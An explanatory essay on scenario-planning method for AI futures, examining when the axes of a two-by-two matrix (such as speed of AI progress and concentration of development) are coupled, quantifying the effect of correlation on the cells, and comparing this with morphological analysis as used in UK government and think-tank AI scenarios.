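# Dependence between the axes of AI scenarios, and when a two-by-two matrix stops giving four futures

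## What a two-by-two matrix assumes, and what coupling does to it

When nobody can forecast the future with confidence, scenario planners write several short accounts of how the world might turn out, instead of one forecast, and ask how a policy or an investment would fare in each. The UK Government Office for Science, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), describes scenarios as evidence-informed narratives about a range of plausible futures and stresses that they are not predictions. A department drafting a policy on retraining workers can test it against one scenario where AI progress slows and another where it accelerates, to see which parts would work in both.

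Scenario planning began in military planning shortly after the Second World War, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell made it famous in business in the 1970s. The literature now contains at least 23 distinct approaches, according to Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, but the two-by-two matrix dominates. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The Current state of scenario development*, observed that consultants had adopted it as the default for all their scenario work. Bishop and colleagues credit the matrix to Pierre Wack of Shell, while Derbyshire and colleagues credit Global Business Network, a consultancy that former Shell employees founded. The latter attribute its spread to the fact that it needs little time or money, at a time in the 1980s when managers had less time and strategy departments had less money. Planners usually use the matrix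 to test whether a medium- or long-term policy is robust across a range of environments, as the foresight journal Futuribles notes in *Scenario Building*.

### From an uncertainty to a cell

Derbyshire and colleagues break the method into eight stages and illustrate them with an imaginary mining company that supplies rare-earth metals for electric-car batteries. The planners ask what the company will be worth in five years and list the forces that could affect the answer. They group forces that cause one another into clusters and express each cluster as a single outcome, such as the number of electric cars sold. They give each outcome two extreme but plausible values, which for car sales are 20 million and 100 million. They then rank the clusters by uncertainty and keep the top two, which in this example are electric-car sales and the Bank of England's base rate, with extremes of −2 and 15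 percent for the rate. In the last three stages they cross the two outcomes, sketch the four combinations and write a story for each.

A critical uncertainty is a factor that matters a great deal to the question and is highly uncertain. An axis represents it as a line between two contrasting outcomes. Two crossed axes make a grid of four cells, one for each combination of outcomes.

Planners consider causal links early in this procedure, when they build their clusters. They then rank the clusters one at a time, and no later stage requires them to compare the two they select. But even the textbook pair is not fully independent, because a base rate of 15 percent would make car loans expensive.

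For AI, a common pair is the speed of progress and the concentration of development, meaning how few actors build the most capable systems. The Centre for Future Generations, in *The future of AI*, uses both. The Centre, a European think tank, counts progress as fast if AI-automated research drives rapid growth towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents, and as gradual if it levels off into narrower applications. Development is centralised under a single dominant actor or decentralised across several competing ones. Crossing the two gives this grid:

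| | One dominant developer | Several competing developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | A leader automates its own research and leaves the rest behind | Rivals reach highly autonomous systems at about the same time |
| **Slow progress** | Capabilities level off and one company owns the useful products | Capabilities level off and cheap, similar models are everywhere |

Concentration here depends on the number of leading developers. Counting states instead could put the same world in a different column. For example, if three American companies were in a close race and far ahead of everyone abroad, capability would be dispersed among developers but concentrated in one state.

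The Centre ended up with five scenarios, not four. Its "Plateau" belongs in the bottom right cell, and "Take-off", in which an American and a Chinese developer race each other to superintelligence, belongs in the top right. In *Advanced AI*, the paper version of the same scenarios, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the two dimensions have no precise definition and that the placement of each scenario is approximate. This matters little for their scenarios, because they built them from a longer list of factors and used the two axes mostly as a map for the reader, on which a cell can stay empty. Coupling does more harm when a team generates its scenarios from the grid, because the team then has to write something in every cell, whether or not the combination makes sense.

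The way a team words the two ends of an axis can also combine separate questions. In its guide to the technique, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) gives the pace of AI adoption as an example of an axis, with "rapid, equitable adoption" at one end and "slow, uneven adoption" at the other. This combines how quickly people adopt AI with how evenly they adopt it. Rapid but uneven adoption is plausible, but it has no place on the axis. The Government Office for Science deliberately combines several questions in its "distribution and model access" axis. At one end, a few companies and countries monopolise the frontier, closed models far outperform open ones, and prices are high. At the other end, all of this is reversed.

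The ends of an axis also go out of date. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), published in February, lists four classes of progress to 2030 that the OECD judged plausible. In the slowest, gains hit fundamental limits soon after 2025. By June the Government Office for Science had set the slow end of its own capability axis much higher. In its slow scenarios progress slows only after 2028, and even the lowest score on the axis means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026. "Slow" therefore describes a different world in each source, and its link to concentration may differ too.

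### Three meanings of "independent"

A two-by-two matrix gives four futures only if either outcome on one axis can occur with either outcome on the other. The axes are coupled if knowing the outcome on one changes how likely each outcome is on the other. Guides to the method often tell planners to avoid coupling by picking independent axes, but "independent" can mean at least three things.

Two axes are *logically independent* if no combination of their outcomes contradicts itself. One can check this by reading the definitions. For example, fast progress is compatible with several developers at the frontier, because fast progress does not by definition require a single winner. If a team had defined "fast" as one developer pulling away from the others, that combination would contradict itself.

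*Causal independence* means that neither outcome drives the other and no third factor drives both. Speed and concentration seem unlikely to be independent in this sense. A developer whose AI accelerates its own research might pull ahead of its rivals, and the price of computing power could affect both how fast frontier AI advances and how many companies can afford to develop it.

Two outcomes are *statistically independent* if learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. If the pace of progress and concentration were independent, someone who learned that progress to 2030 had been fast would give the same odds on concentration as before.

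Showing that every combination of outcomes is logically possible is easy and proves little about how likely each one is. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, sorted AI crises along three two-way axes and sampled scenarios at all eight combinations. Such an exercise can show that all eight are conceivable, but not that they are comparably likely. The researchers did not intend to show comparable likelihood, since they selected scenarios for variety and severity.

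Axes can also fail the causal test and pass the statistical one. Suppose fast progress helps the leader extend its lead, but also frightens governments into funding rivals. If the two effects are equally strong, they cancel, and knowing the speed of progress doesn't help an observer predict concentration, even though speed influences concentration in two ways. A team would be unwise to rely on this balance, because a policy change could remove one effect and leave the other.

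Selection can make independent axes dependent. Suppose speed and concentration have no causal connection, but either very fast progress or a crowd of careless developers can cause a serious AI crisis. A team that studies only crises will find that the slow cases nearly always involve many developers, since something other than speed must have caused those crises. Within that set, knowing a case's position on one axis helps predict its position on the other, though it wouldn't in the world at large. The same effect can arise in any scenario library that starts from disasters.

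The best published example of a mismatch between the tests is in the Centre for Future Generations' methodology, which explains how the team cut 25 candidate factors to nine. One filter was "causal independence", meaning that the nine should be as separate as possible in cause and effect, so that each adds its own variation. Two of the nine still conflicted. A "clear front-runner" is a developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors, while a "narrow US lead" means that the top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one. Both cannot be true if the front-runner is American. They can both be true if it is Chinese, because an American developer that trails is also less than a year ahead, or if it is an international consortium. The Centre ruled the pair out except where a multilateral agreement coordinates development. The contradiction therefore depends on an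 assumption about who leads, and a filter for causal independence could not detect it.

If a cell is contradictory but each of its two outcomes is possible on its own, the axes cannot be statistically independent. Independence would make the cell's probability the product of two positive numbers, but a contradiction has probability zero.

UNDP's guide uses a fourth meaning of independence, asking for two drivers that do not overlap "in scope or effects". Avoiding overlap in scope is sensible, but drivers can overlap in effects without being coupled. Speed and concentration might both affect wages, for example, and this alone would not link one to the other. The guide also tells teams to look for high-impact drivers and notes that these often have many interdependencies. That advice makes the independence rule harder to follow, because the drivers most worth putting on an axis are likely to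 have the most connections, including to each other.

### Implausible cells and redundant cells

A matrix can lose a scenario in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

An implausible cell is a combination that the couplings make very unlikely or contradictory. The Centre for Future Generations discarded scenarios in which the United States and China run an all-out strategic AI race even though nobody has automated AI research. It reasoned that governments would not make AI such a high national security priority without the runaway gains that automated research could bring. A reader can dispute this judgement about causes, because states have raced for technologies out of hope and fear before.

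A redundant cell could happen, but it doesn't differ from another cell in any way that matters for the decision. The Centre also gives an example of this. It argues that if AI research isn't automated, systems are less likely to become highly capable and agentic, so it matters less whether anyone has found a reliable way to align them (to make them pursue their developers' goals). On this view, if a matrix crosses alignment difficulty with the speed of progress, the two slow-progress cells are roughly equivalent for the decision, even though alignment could turn out to be hard in one and easy in the other.

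This kind of redundancy can occur without coupling. Even if alignment were equally likely to be hard or easy at any speed of progress, the two slow cells would still merge for a planner who cares only about loss of control. A test for correlation will miss this, because the axes are linked through their consequences rather than their probabilities. Whether the cells merge also depends on the decision. An organisation that funds long-term alignment research would want to keep the two slow cells apart, since a stall could end. The Government Office for Science warns that slower progress may leave institutions more exposed to a sudden breakthrough later. Two of its own slow scenarios differ sharply on its security axis, which covers both malicious use and human control over AI systems. Defences mostly keep pace with attacks in "Slow Burn" but not in "Open Frontier". A planner who took "alignment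 matters less when progress is slow" to mean "safety matters less when progress is slow" would wrongly merge these two scenarios.

The Centre for Future Generations looked for redundant cells by asking whether changing one factor would alter a scenario's policy implications. If it would not, the team merged the variant into another scenario. The team also left out futures with powerful open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) but no large-scale misuse. It thought these futures were plausible but considered them less relevant to policymakers, and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. Neither reason involves coupling between the factors.

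In practice, it can be hard to tell an implausible cell from a redundant one. In *Scenario planning how to test scenarios*, a consultant at Serious Insights recalls a project for the University System of Georgia with five uncertainties about education, including degrees versus portfolios, scheduled versus just-in-time learning, and standardised tests versus demonstrations of skill. They turned out to be proxies for one another, and using any two as axes would have produced similar stories in the different quadrants. In theory, tightly linked axes should give two plausible cells and two implausible ones. The stories may come out similar because writers who have to fill an implausible cell soften it until it resembles its neighbour.

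### How much correlation it takes

*Scenario Planning*, an unsigned online guide, gives the bluntest version of the usual warning, which is that once the axes are correlated, "the matrix collapses to two scenarios". Simple arithmetic shows how strong the correlation has to be for that to happen.

Many scenario planners would object to assigning probabilities to the cells. Derbyshire and colleagues recount that Shell avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because they require a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, which nobody has for the distant future. The Government Office for Science likewise gives no likelihoods and says that the real future will mix elements of its scenarios. The objection is a strong one against anyone who claims to know that a given cell has a 17 percent chance. The percentages below are meant only to show how the balance between cells shifts as a coupling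 gets stronger.

Suppose that each uncertainty follows a bell-shaped (normal) distribution and that the pair is jointly normal. Split each axis at its median, so that fast and slow are equally likely, and so are concentrated and dispersed. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation on one axis that the other accounts for. If fast progress tends to go with concentration, r is positive. The two matching cells are then fast-and-concentrated and slow-and-dispersed, and each has the probability

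1/4 + arcsin(r) / (2π).

*The Bivariate Normal Copula* (Meyer, 2009) derives this formula and traces it back to Stieltjes in 1889. Exact formulas for such regions are rare, as SAS notes in *Compute multivariate normal orthant probabilities*, but this one can be explained geometrically. Let X be speed and let concentration be rX + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z is a second bell-shaped quantity unrelated to X. Plotted against each other, X and Z form a round cloud of points, equally dense in every direction from the centre. The "fast" points are the half of the cloud on one side of a straight line through the centre, and the "concentrated" points are the half on one side of another such line. The two halves overlap in a wedge. When r is zero, the lines cross at right angles and the wedge is a quarter of the circle. As r rises from zero, the wedge widens by an angle of arcsin(r). Because the cloud is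 round, the probability of being both fast and concentrated is the wedge's angle divided by a full turn, 2π. Each mismatched cell is the rest of one half, with probability 1/4 − arcsin(r)/(2π).

Four percentages are awkward to compare, so it helps to summarize the grid with one number, the effective number of cells. This is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the probability of each cell. Entropy measures uncertainty about which cell will come true, and its exponential is the number of equally likely cells that would leave the same uncertainty. The result is 4 when all four cells are equally likely, and 2 when two are equally likely and the others are impossible.

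| Correlation r | Each matching cell | Each mismatched cell | Effective number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 17% | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 10% | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 45% | 5% | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 48% | 2% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 2.0 |

A correlation (r) of 0.5 would count as a substantial finding in most social science, but it barely changes the grid. At 0.8, one axis accounts for 64 percent of the variation on the other, yet there is still a one-in-five chance of landing in one of the two mismatched cells, where fast progress arrives with several developers at the frontier or slow progress leaves one in charge. Few planners would ignore that chance. To push each mismatched cell down to 1 percent, r would have to reach about 0.998. As r nears 1, the probability of each mismatched cell shrinks only with the square root of 1 − r, so halving it means closing three quarters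 of the remaining gap. For example, raising r from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers each cell from 10 percent to 5.

Strong correlation between the axes makes two of the four cells less likely, but only perfect correlation rules both out. Saying that the matrix "collapses to two" is therefore true when correlation is perfect and misleading in almost every other case.

A negative correlation between the axes makes the mixed cells more likely and the high-high and low-low cells less likely. The OECD (2024) based four scenarios of global AI governance on a matrix with safety and responsibility on one axis and inclusion and access on the other. Two of the scenarios show a system that pursues one goal at the expense of the other. If that trade-off held in general, the less likely scenarios would be the best case, where governance achieves both goals, and the worst, where it achieves neither, which are probably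 the two that readers remember.

Uneven probabilities and redundant cells also lower the effective number. If the axes are uncorrelated but fast progress has a probability of 20 percent and concentration 70 percent, the effective number is 3.0, lower than for evenly split axes with a correlation of 0.8. Redundancy can lower it further. If two of four equally likely cells have the same implications, three distinct cells remain, at 25, 25 and 50 percent, and the effective number is 2.8. Correlation alone would have to reach about 0.94 to lower it that far. A team that checks its axes for correlation but not whether the cells differ in their implications may therefore miss the larger problem.

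The figures in the table cover whole quadrants, so progress slightly faster than the median with slightly less concentration than the median counts as "fast and dispersed". Planners who follow the eight stages write about extremes, where correlation makes mismatched outcomes much rarer relative to matching ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both uncertainties land more than one standard deviation from the middle is about 6 percent for each matching corner and about 0.4 percent for each mismatched corner. That ratio is roughly sixteen to one, compared with two to one for whole quadrants. At a correlation of 0.8, each mismatched corner has a chance of less than one in ten thousand. Whether a coupling effectively rules out a cell therefore depends on how extreme a world the team meant to put there. Moderately fast progress with a handful of rivals can remain a realistic possibility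 under a coupling that all but rules out an explosive take-off with dozens of equals.

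## The case for choosing axes that vary independently

One way to deal with coupled axes is to keep the matrix and choose axes that vary independently. The matrix is valuable because it is simple. Four stories are few enough to remember, and two facts are enough to tell them apart. Jay Ogilvy, in Stratfor's *Scenario Planning and Strategic Forecasting* (2015), calls four a good number because people confuse the scenarios when there are more than five, and when there are three they tend to pick the most moderate and forget the other two. Ramirez and Wilkinson warn in *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* that the technique is harder than it looks, but they too find its apparent simplicity highly attractive.

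Correcting the axes also takes little time if a team does it early. *Scenarios* (2024), a UK Government worksheet for workshop facilitators, allows 45 to 60 minutes for choosing them. Ogilvy estimates that a full project takes three or four months, so a team that rejects a bad pair in the first workshop loses little work. The team also has only one relationship to check between two axes, compared with 36 among nine uncertainties.

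Ogilvy's example is a 1984 matrix in which one of the three big Detroit carmakers crossed fuel prices with consumer values. The company had spent decades planning for cheap fuel and traditional tastes. World oil markets have little to do with how traditional American car buyers are, so all four combinations were credible. They also called for different products, since expensive fuel favoured smaller cars and less traditional buyers might want minivans and SUVs.

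### Where the rule comes from

The advice to pick independent axes belongs to the tradition of Global Business Network (GBN), whose founders included Peter Schwartz and Kees van der Heijden, according to Derbyshire and colleagues. Schwartz popularised the matrix in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). Ogilvy edited GBN's essay series, which opened with van der Heijden's *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*.

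The tradition's own instructions do not make independence a strict rule. In Ogilvy's version, participants vote on which uncertainties matter most, the team clusters closely related items, and the group then settles on two. The Monitor Institute's *What If?*, a guide for nonprofit organisations that follows the GBN process, explains how to choose axes without explicitly requiring independence. Teams quickly imagine all four scenarios and then ask, "Do the combined critical uncertainties produce believable and useful stories of the future?" If the answer is no, they should try another pair.

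*The Futures Toolkit*, from the UK Government, has teams sort their candidate axes into two categories, for example technological and social, and says "the categories should be independent of each other". It reasons that the axes will then be different enough to give interesting and contrasting scenarios. This is a reason to want variety, but it has little to do with probability, because a technological axis and a social axis can seem very different and still be correlated.

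### Testing a pair

The quickest way to test a pair of axes is to sketch all four cells. The Monitor Institute's guide illustrates this by crossing the size of government with the strength of the economy. A strong economy with bigger government might bring a generous safety net and a narrower income gap. A weak economy with smaller government might leave social services crumbling, although necessity could spur local innovation. The guide sketches only those two cells, but the mixed cells are more likely to be implausible. This pair passes the test because governments often spend more in a recession, and a government could shrink during a boom.

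A cell is probably implausible if it is hard to write a story for, and two cells may be redundant if they produce the same story. This test can fail because a good writer can make almost anything believable, especially once a team has committed to the axes. In the UK Government's worksheet, groups fix the axes, spend 15 minutes on each quadrant and name all four scenarios before the facilitator asks how the scenarios resemble one another. The worksheet has no step for going back to change an axis. It would be better to ask about resemblance before the scenarios are named, while changing an axis is still easy.

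A more direct test is to ask whether learning one outcome would change anyone's view of the other. For example, a team can estimate the chance that one developer has a clear lead in 2030 if AI progress has been fast, and then the chance if progress has been slow. If the answers are 70 percent and 30 percent, and the team thinks fast and slow progress equally likely, then fast progress with a clear leader and slow progress without one get 35 percent each, and the other two cells get 15 percent each. That is equivalent to about 3.7 equally likely cells, so the axes are independent enough for the matrix to be useful. Answers of 90 and 10 percent would reduce the equivalent to 2.8, and the team should probably reconsider the axes.

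Listing the causes of each outcome and looking for any that appear on both lists helps make these answers more reliable. The UK Government's toolkit unintentionally provides an example in its matrix for a project on reaching net zero emissions. One axis is social cohesion and trust in institutions, and the other is growth and technological progress. Although one is social and the other technological, they can still share a cause, because the team built each from three narrower uncertainties. The social axis includes whether businesses accept strict emissions targets, and the growth axis includes whether investors fund new homes that meet net zero standards. A credible government commitment to climate regulation would affect both. Combining uncertainties into broad axes creates more of these links, because three on each axis make nine pairs that could share a cause.

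### Repairing a pair

The simplest remedy is to replace one axis with the next most important uncertainty on the list. This takes almost no work, but the scenarios may then leave out something the planner needed to think about.

If two axes nearly always move together, a team can merge them and use the freed axis for a different uncertainty. Merging is safe only when combinations where the two diverge don't matter, because a merged axis can't represent them.

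When one axis combines several questions, the remedy is to split it. In the UK Government worksheet's pandemic example, one axis runs from a short pandemic with decisive government responses, fast vaccines and no recurrence to the opposite of all these. The second axis runs from cross-border collaboration to nationalism. The axes are coupled because collaboration could speed up vaccine development. A team could split the first axis and keep one question that depends mainly on the virus, such as how easily people spread it before they have symptoms. Collaboration and nationalism would then both be credible whatever the virus was like.

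That repair also changes one axis from an outcome to one of its causes, and the same can be done for AI. Suppose fast progress tends to concentrate development in fewer companies, with a correlation of 0.8 between speed and concentration. Concentration also depends on other things, such as how well developers protect their secrets and whether competition authorities block mergers. If the team replaces concentration with those other causes, and they are unrelated to speed, the four cells become equally likely.

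However, the new axis does not change how speed and concentration are related. If it captures everything except speed that affects concentration, then in the earlier bell-shaped model, development is dispersed only about 41 percent of the time when progress is fast and the other causes favour many developers. The overall chance of fast progress with dispersed development is still 10 percent. Two of the four new cells also have middling concentration on average, so a planner who wanted to examine extremes may find them disappointing.

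A team can also replace two related axes with something they both affect. Speed and concentration, for example, both influence what customers pay for the best AI systems. A company that uses AI but doesn't build it might put that price on one axis and something less closely related, such as public trust, on the other.

### What the remedies did in two sets of AI scenarios

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, makes the most deliberate attempt to select AI uncertainties for independence. It cut 25 parameters to nine by looking for factors in the middle of the causal chain. This meant avoiding factors so far upstream that they matter only through other factors, or so far downstream that they just follow from them.

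Its published tables list ten rejected parameters as upstream and three as downstream. Chip supply was upstream because shortages matter mainly by making automated AI research less likely. A public backlash was upstream because it could stop developers from building larger models and make an international safety agreement more likely. Job losses were downstream because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. Rapid uptake was also downstream because it depends on capability, competition and whether safeguards work well enough for companies to release their products.

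Dropping downstream factors reduces overlap, but dropping upstream factors can have the opposite effect, because an upstream factor may be a common cause of two that remain. The Centre for Future Generations rejected information security at AI companies for being upstream. It explained that poor security makes powerful open models more likely, through leaks, and could let China catch up by stealing intellectual property. Powerful open-weight models and a narrow US lead are both among the nine factors it kept. Leaving security off the list leaves the two linked and makes it harder for a reader to see why they might occur together.

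Some of the Centre's reasons for keeping parameters also link them to each other. It kept the "clear front-runner" partly because a large lead would give a developer more time to work on alignment, which is another of the nine parameters. It kept open-weight models partly because they limit how far one actor can pull ahead. Two other parameters are almost nested, since it is hard to imagine AI agents making the whole AI research process at least three times faster without being able to reliably do routine office tasks of more than five steps. Even after this filtering, the Centre needed rules to exclude combinations that did not fit together.

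The filter made the list less repetitive, but it did not make the nine factors independent. They are still probably more useful than nine unrelated facts about AI would have been.

The Government Office for Science split one axis and moved factors between others when it updated its 2023 scenarios in June 2026, following comments from peer reviewers. The old adoption axis included effects on jobs. The Office gave labour displacement its own axis to separate how widely people use AI from how far it replaces workers. It also moved constraints on progress, such as shortages of computing power and data, from the ownership and access axis to the capability axis, citing "a more direct correlation".

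Scoring adoption and displacement separately made room for at least one distinct future. In "Augmented Growth", adoption scores 4 out of 5 but displacement only 2, because humans still supervise most tasks and firms mostly use AI to produce more. "Transformation Economy" has the same capability score and slightly higher adoption, at 5, but displacement is 4 and only half of the workers who lose their jobs find new ones. A single axis could not have shown this difference clearly. Still, the two scores rarely differ much across the scenarios. Both are 1 in "Slow Burn" and 3 in "Open Frontier".

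The Office gave job losses an axis, while the Centre for Future Generations treated them as repetition and dropped them. The Centre was right if job losses mostly follow from autonomy. The two futures above suggest that this is too simple for employment policy, since similar systems could replace workers or assist them depending on what firms and regulators do. The Centre was writing about advanced AI in general, while the Office's scenarios have to serve every government department.

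Moving the constraints achieved less, because computing power still affects distribution in the new scenarios. In "Transformation Economy", only two US companies can afford the computing power and capital that the leading systems require. In "Augmented Growth", shortages limit access to the best systems, how widely organisations use AI and how many jobs they automate. The constraints are now categorised more neatly, but they remain a common cause of outcomes on several axes. The Government Office for Science also acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume higher capability will drive higher adoption, and that adoption could lag behind capability if access is limited or laws and organisations are slow to change.

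### When both axes run from good to bad

The OECD's matrix of safety against inclusion has a different problem. Both axes are goals, so one end of each is plainly better than the other.

Readers can easily see such a grid as a single diagonal from good to bad, with two partial successes in the middle, even when the axes are independent. If all four cells were equally likely, a policymaker could still learn little from the two extreme ones except that success is better than failure. The Monitor Institute warns against sets that amount to a best, a worst and a most likely world, and the UK Government's toolkit notes that the ends of an axis need not be positive or negative.

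The OECD's choice of axes is defensible. They come from the main strands of the policy debate, and a matrix of goals shows what governments might give up by pursuing one goal over the other. The two middle scenarios are useful for this. But for testing a policy against conditions that policymakers don't control, axes whose ends each bring advantages and problems would be better. The Government Office for Science's distribution axis comes closer to this. In "Open Frontier", many companies and countries compete, which makes AI affordable and reduces dependence on the United States, but also makes malicious use harder to contain.

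### Importance against independence

The most independent pair of axes may not be the most important pair. In the UK Government's worksheet, each participant votes for one axis in each of the two categories. If the two most important uncertainties are both technological, such as how capable AI becomes and whether developers can control it, the group cannot choose both and will end up with a social axis that fewer people would have put in their top two.

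Derbyshire and colleagues would start with the factors that have the broadest and most critical bearing on the question, then choose the two with the lowest "evidential weight". They take this idea from the economist John Maynard Keynes and use it to mean how complete the relevant evidence is, which is separate from probability. In an example they borrow, a woman is asked to bet on tennis matches. She knows the players in one match well and expects it to be very close, but she has never heard of either player in another. She might put the odds at 50 percent both times, but her second judgement is more uncertain in their sense because it rests on far less evidence.

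To compare factors, a team would judge how much it knows for certain about what drives each one, where it knows its evidence is incomplete, and how much room there is for causes nobody has thought of. These judgements are rough, and the team has to debate them. The comparison is meant to stop managers from planning mainly around what they already understand. Derbyshire and colleagues cite Nokia, which had plenty of evidence about what phone buyers valued at the time but failed to anticipate how touchscreens and internet access would change the market.

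This is a good argument against choosing axes merely because they are tidy. But both parts of the criterion make independence harder. Broad factors have more causes, so two of them are more likely to share one. And if a team knows little about what drives either factor, it cannot be confident that the same thing doesn't drive both. Clustering related forces beforehand removes only the overlaps that someone has noticed.

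Defenders of the matrix can argue that approximate independence is enough. The arithmetic largely supports this, since even a correlation of 0.5 leaves the equivalent of 3.8 equally likely cells. A team can therefore choose the pair of axes that matters most and change it only if the two are severely correlated. This seems more sensible than searching for perfectly independent axes, which are unlikely to exist among the important AI uncertainties. But a team that accepts some correlation should choose less extreme endpoints for its axes, since correlation affects the extreme corners most.

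Choosing independent axes helps less when the planner wants to know how two variables are related. A ministry that wants to know whether fast AI progress would leave it dependent on a single foreign supplier needs both the speed of progress and the concentration of suppliers in its scenarios. Replacing either one would make the axes more independent, but the matrix would no longer address the ministry's question.

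## The case for using more axes and removing combinations that do not fit

A planner who needs both variables can keep them and use the link between them. If a team believes that fast progress helps a leading developer extend its lead, replacing one of the axes discards that information about the future. On this view, a team should list every combination of outcomes across all the uncertainties that matter, then remove the combinations whose outcomes do not fit together.

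Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024), in *N-Factorial Scenarios*, complain that the standard procedure lets a third factor only replace one of the first two. They quote a 2011 textbook in which Wright and Cairns treat an implausible cell as proof that the two factors are not independent, and tell the team to merge them and take the next factor on its list. The team's scenarios then leave out what it learned about how the two factors are related.

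### How morphological analysis works

The usual method for handling many uncertainties at once is morphological analysis. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed it in the 1940s to search systematically through possible designs, such as types of jet engine. Russell Rhyne adapted it in the 1970s to describe whole futures. From the 1990s, Tom Ritchey, then at Sweden's defence research agency, developed a computer-aided version called general morphological analysis.

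The team first lists the uncertainties and the possible outcomes of each. A combination contains one outcome for every uncertainty, so the number of combinations is the product of the numbers of outcomes. The team then compares outcomes two at a time and rejects pairs that could not hold in the same world, a step Ritchey calls cross-consistency assessment. The team removes every combination that contains a rejected pair, groups or samples the rest, and writes stories for them.

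Suppose a team has three uncertainties: whether progress is fast or slow, whether one developer dominates or several compete, and whether open-weight models match the best closed ones. These make eight combinations. The team might decide that no developer can stay dominant if anyone can download a model as good as its own. It would then remove two combinations, one with fast progress and one with slow, and keep six. The remaining scenarios still cover both concentration and openness, and they reflect the dependence between them.

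Ritchey gives three grounds for rejecting a pair. A pair is logically contradictory if the definitions clash, for example if a single company holds the only frontier model in one outcome and anyone can download a frontier model in the other. It is empirically implausible if the definitions allow it but the evidence suggests it would not happen. The judgement about the dominant developer is empirical, because a company could stay dominant through its customers or data centres even after its model became public. A pair is normatively unacceptable if the planners would not tolerate it. Ritchey advises using this third ground with great care and labelling it clearly.

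Rejecting combinations on normative grounds makes sense when the rows of the table are choices. A government comparing packages of policies can strike out any package it would never adopt. Normative grounds make much less sense for uncertainties outside the planner's control, because an unacceptable future can still happen, and preparing for such futures is one of the main reasons to write scenarios. Recording the ground for each rejection also shows which rejections to recheck later, since an empirical judgement about AI may no longer hold after the next few model releases, while a contradiction will remain one.

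Checking pairs takes little work because their number grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. A set of n two-way axes has 2ⁿ combinations and 2n(n − 1) pairs of outcomes.

| Uncertainties | Combinations | Pairs of outcomes to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5, with two outcomes each | 32 | 40 |
| 6, with two outcomes each | 64 | 60 |
| 9, with two outcomes each | 512 | 144 |
| 14, with three or four outcomes each | 15,116,544 | 981 |

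With five axes, there are more pairs of outcomes than full combinations. Pairs are still easier to judge, because an expert considers two outcomes at a time instead of five, and each rejected pair removes eight of the 32 combinations. With 14 uncertainties, nobody could read all the combinations, but a group could judge the 981 pairs in a few days.

The list will miss some possible worlds if the outcomes on an axis don't cover every case. Roth and colleagues argue that outcomes should be mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive, so that every possible world falls under exactly one of them. "Capitalist or socialist" fails this test because an economy could be neither. Asking two yes-or-no questions, whether it is capitalist and whether it is socialist, covers the missing cases. Many AI axes also leave out cases, because they offer only two extremes and nothing in between.

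### Thirty-two combinations and five scenarios

The British government used this method for its first set of AI scenarios, *AI 2030 Scenarios*. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) built the set in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit and published it in April 2025. Over 70 experts from industry, academia and government contributed. The team grouped 27 narrow uncertainties into five broader ones: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It then gave each one two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

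That made 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts then voted for the ones they thought would make a diverse and interesting set, and the top five became the scenarios.

GO-Science doesn't list the pairs it rejected or the 13 combinations that survived, so nobody outside the project can check its decisions. The team may have rejected as few as four pairs. For example, exactly 13 of the 32 combinations remain if high A cannot occur with high B, high B with high C, high C with high D, or high D with high E. Four is the minimum if the team rejected only pairs, but it may equally have rejected many pairs that ruled out some of the same combinations.

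GO-Science does publish the outcomes that its experts thought "most strongly coherent" with each end of each axis:

| Outcome | Most coherent with |
|---|---|
| Higher capability | Controlled access, less safe, lower cooperation |
| Lower capability | Open access, less safe |
| Controlled access | Higher capability, higher use, higher cooperation |
| Open access | Lower capability, less safe |
| More safe | Higher use, higher cooperation |
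| Less safe | Open access, higher capability |
| Higher use | Controlled access, more safe, higher cooperation |
| Lower use | Open access, less safe |
| Higher cooperation | Controlled access, more safe, higher use |
| Lower cooperation | Less safe, higher capability |

These judgements cover 14 of the 40 possible pairs, and most come with a short reason. The experts linked high capability to controlled access because large technology firms would probably have driven the progress and the systems would need a lot of data and computing power. They thought low capability would let open-source developers catch up. They linked high capability to low cooperation because powerful systems could set off an arms race. They also linked controlled access to high use because big firms are better at getting people to adopt a technology.

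Some of these links come partly from the way GO-Science worded its axes. "Controlled access" includes higher investment per model and higher computing requirements, and the reason given for linking it to high capability is that more computing power produces more capable models. That link would not hold in a world where a few firms control access to small, cheap models. Similarly, "less safe" includes safety work that progresses more slowly than AI, so fast AI progress makes a "less safe" world more likely even if safety researchers do equally good work.

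The experts also paired both high and low capability with less safety. Advanced systems could outpace the safeguards, while a wide array of weaker systems could be hard to regulate and easy to misuse. Both stories are reasonable, but together they mean that a planner can infer little about how safe AI will be from how capable it becomes. The table therefore shows which stories the experts found easy to tell, and a team would be wrong to read it as a list of correlations. Some of its entries also conflict when a team tries to apply them all at once.

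GO-Science called its two-way axes an unrealistic simplification. It restored some detail at the end by scoring each scenario from 1 to 5 for capability, openness, safety, breadth of use and cooperation, with higher scores meaning more of each.

| Axis | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
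| Capability | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

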